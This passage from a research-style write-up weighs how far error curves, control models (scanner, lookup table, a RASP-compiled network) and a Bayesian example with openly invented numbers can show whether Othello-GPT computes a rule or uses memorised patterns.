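| Dziri and colleagues | No | No | Written working; training frequency |
| Zhou and colleagues | Not tested | Separated two answer formats, not two known mechanisms | Some internal evidence for the counting task |
| Li, Guo and Andreas | No | Yes, with two curves | Probes and interventions |
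| Gatmiry and colleagues, sorting | No | Yes | Removal of an attention layer |

In the three studies with a clear contrast between mechanisms, accuracy at longer lengths distinguished them, but final accuracy at familiar lengths did not. Gatmiry and colleagues still needed an intervention to tell which mechanism produced which curve. Five selected studies can't establish a general success rate, but they do suggest that a flat curve on familiar Othello lines is weak evidence of rule use. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a study of arithmetic, similarly treats probes as a starting point for causal tests.

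### Control models for Othello

Researchers could measure how informative the Othello test is by running it on programs whose mechanisms they already know. Three would cover the main possibilities:

| Control | How it works | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Replays the game and steps along each line | A small random failure rate, the same for every line |
| Lookup table | Replays the game and checks 960 separate entries | Entries fail more often if their patterns were rare in training |
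| Noisy scanner | Overlooks some captures during replay, then scans the resulting board | A misread board |

All three should have the same overall miss rate as Othello-GPT, so that only the distribution of errors differs. The scanner should also run once with no random failures. If it then appeared to make any mistakes, the scoring program would have a bug. A version limited to three steps would show the pattern of errors to expect from a missing layer.

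For the lookup table, researchers could count how often each pattern occurs in a large sample of random games and try several relationships between frequency and error. A noisy scanner that overlooks whole captures is more realistic than one that changes squares independently.

Researchers could generate many sets of results from each control and ask someone to identify the mechanism from the error curves without seeing the labels. If that person often confused the lookup table with the scanner, a flat curve from Othello-GPT would be equally ambiguous. The same test would show whether adding data on false alarms, pattern frequency or withheld lines made the mechanism easier to identify.

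A control for the internal evidence must be a network, because ordinary programs have no neurons to inspect. Zhou and colleagues describe an existing compiler that turns programs written in RASP, the language on which RASP-L is based, into transformer weights. RASP has no loops, but a programmer could write out the six possible steps of a scan. The resulting network would take a board as input, one token per square. If the methods used on Othello-GPT found only "separate heuristics" in this network, they would be unable to detect a parallel rule, as the forum commenter feared.

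Trained controls would also help, although their mechanisms would be less certain. A recurrent network can update one board representation after each move. A transformer that writes out the board after every move can also reuse its earlier results, which *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) identifies as the key to better state tracking. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), a network repeats the same layers more times for harder problems, which improves its accuracy on longer inputs. If these models had flat error curves on withheld lines while Othello-GPT's curve rose, Othello-GPT's fixed number of layers would become a more likely cause of the rise.

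### How far a flat curve should change one's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Here it is the chance of the result if the model uses a rule, divided by the chance if the model learned separate patterns. Multiplying the prior odds of a rule by this ratio gives the new odds.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The last column assumes that the reader starts out 50% confident that the model uses a rule and considers only these two explanations.

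| Result | Chance with a rule | Chance with separate patterns | Likelihood ratio | New belief in a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lines look flat, but few long lines tested | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Familiar lines look flat, with thousands of long lines | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Familiar lines show a rise in the same large test | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Withheld places are as accurate as familiar ones | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
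| Withheld places are clearly less accurate | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 30% |

The small test provides little evidence because it would probably miss a real difference. In the large test, a model that uses a rule has only an 80% chance of producing a flat curve, because misread boards can make the curve rise. The 50% chance for models that use separate patterns assumes that half of them have complete tables, which produce a flat curve 90% of the time, and half have tables with gaps, which produce one 10% of the time.

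Success on withheld places is much stronger evidence for a rule than a flat curve on familiar lines, because separate patterns rarely produce it. A reader who starts with a 20% belief in a rule would move to 75% after that success, but only to 29% after a flat curve. Multiplying the two results' likelihood ratios would be valid only if the results were independent once the mechanism was known. They may not be, since poor board tracking could affect both.

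The likelihood ratio for familiar lines also depends heavily on how many pattern learners have complete tables. If 90% of them did, instead of half, separate patterns would produce a flat curve 82% of the time, slightly more often than a rule would. The ratio would then be 0.98, and even a perfectly flat result from a large, carefully matched test would be almost no evidence either way.
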